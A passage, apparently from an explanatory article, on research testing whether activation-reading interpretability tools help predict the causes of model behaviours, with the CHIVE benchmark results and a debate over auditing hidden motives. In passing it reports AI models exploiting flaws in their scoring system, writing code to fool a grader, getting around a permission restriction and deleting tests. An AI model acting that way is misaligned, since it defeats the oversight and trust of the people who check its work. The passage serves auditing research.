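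The agent's written explanations can miss causes or get them partly wrong, so the researchers relied only on the measured effects of the edits. They used these to write claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false if by at most 15, and left out edits in between. False claims were still plausible, since the agent had thought them worth testing. After further checks, such as removing edits that changed several things at once, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

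They then gave another model, the predictor, a transcript and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some predictors could also examine Gemma's activations up to five times, using one of three tools: SAE latents with written labels, the natural-language descriptions, or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives AUROCs for three predictors.

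| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language descriptions | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE latents | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3 8B, or when the researchers varied how many times Opus could use a tool.

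The tools did influence the predictions. In one transcript, a user asked about the goals of people who stream video games, and Gemma filled in the name of a streamer the user had not mentioned, which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. Descriptions of Gemma's activations referred to famous streamers, which was accurate but incomplete. The predictor inferred that Gemma had thought of a famous example and lowered its estimate that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 56% to 32%, but changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

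This is again the problem of active versus causal features. The descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues found only three for which any description the predictor had requested stated that one caused the other. Vaguer clues in favour of the claim appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the clues were somewhat informative. But adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the AUROC by just 0.001, apparently because most of what they revealed was already visible in the transcript.

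### How far the result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not patch or steer them, because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against patching or steering. CHIVE also leaves out behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers, and its transcripts are much shorter than a long coding session, so the rare failures that most concern an investigator could differ from the ones it covers.

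In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing, which a tool could detect more easily. Anyone who can sample from the model can also find the answers in this test by running the edits, but investigators most need such tools when they can't design an edit that isolates the suspected cause. The researchers still consider the tools' failure on simpler cases a bad sign.

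Another difference is that system cards often make claims about what a model believed, such as that it regarded getting around a restriction on its permissions as legitimate. Detecting such a state may be valuable even if it didn't cause anything. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that this example is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction if it had thought getting around it was illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Investigators also often take these readings after the model has acted, and a representation of the action at that point may not have caused it. If the engineer found a latent for "obsolete test" after a deletion, the latent might have appeared only once the assistant began to justify itself.

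They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare using the tools with reading the transcript alone, which makes it hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

### Can activations suggest causes that a transcript does not?

In CHIVE, the predictor is given a possible cause and judges whether it is the right one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their tool is most useful for suggesting hypotheses when investigators have only vague ideas. In the case where the model answered in Russian, they doubt they could have thought of a question for an activation oracle that would have led to the same observation. They also argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a leading question, because such an answer might be a plausible guess.

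They tested this on a model that an earlier team, including several of the same researchers, had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. One resulting habit was adding chocolate to recipes. Auditing agents with the natural-language tool could identify the underlying motive without access to the training data, because the tool's descriptions linked such habits to known flaws in scoring systems. SAE latents did not reliably help the agents, because the latents represented individual habits but not what connected them.

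Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the natural-language tool, respond that planted behaviours are easier to detect than natural ones. Narrow training can leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so an auditor would expect to see it active.

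They also tested whether the tool's hypotheses were hard to think of. They described four behaviours from the earlier paper, without the causes, to two Claude models released before that paper and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts for every behaviour and both models. For the switch to Russian, Opus 4.1 did so in all ten attempts and Opus 4.5 in six. In another of the four cases, where a model kept giving a wrong answer despite calculating the right one, the researchers had suspected a memorised error before they used the tool.

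This weakens but doesn't refute the argument that the tool finds causes nobody would have considered. Four published cases are a small sample, and the people who described the behaviours already knew the answers, which may have influenced their wording. An investigator with a good list of guesses still has to decide which to test first, and a reading of the activations might help with that.

The engineer can check this on her own failures. Before anyone looks at the activations, she has a colleague read the logs and list possible causes of the deletions. She then adds any possible causes she finds only in the activations, and tests each cause on the list by editing prompts. If some of the added causes change the failure rate, she has learned something from the activations that her colleague did not find in the logs.
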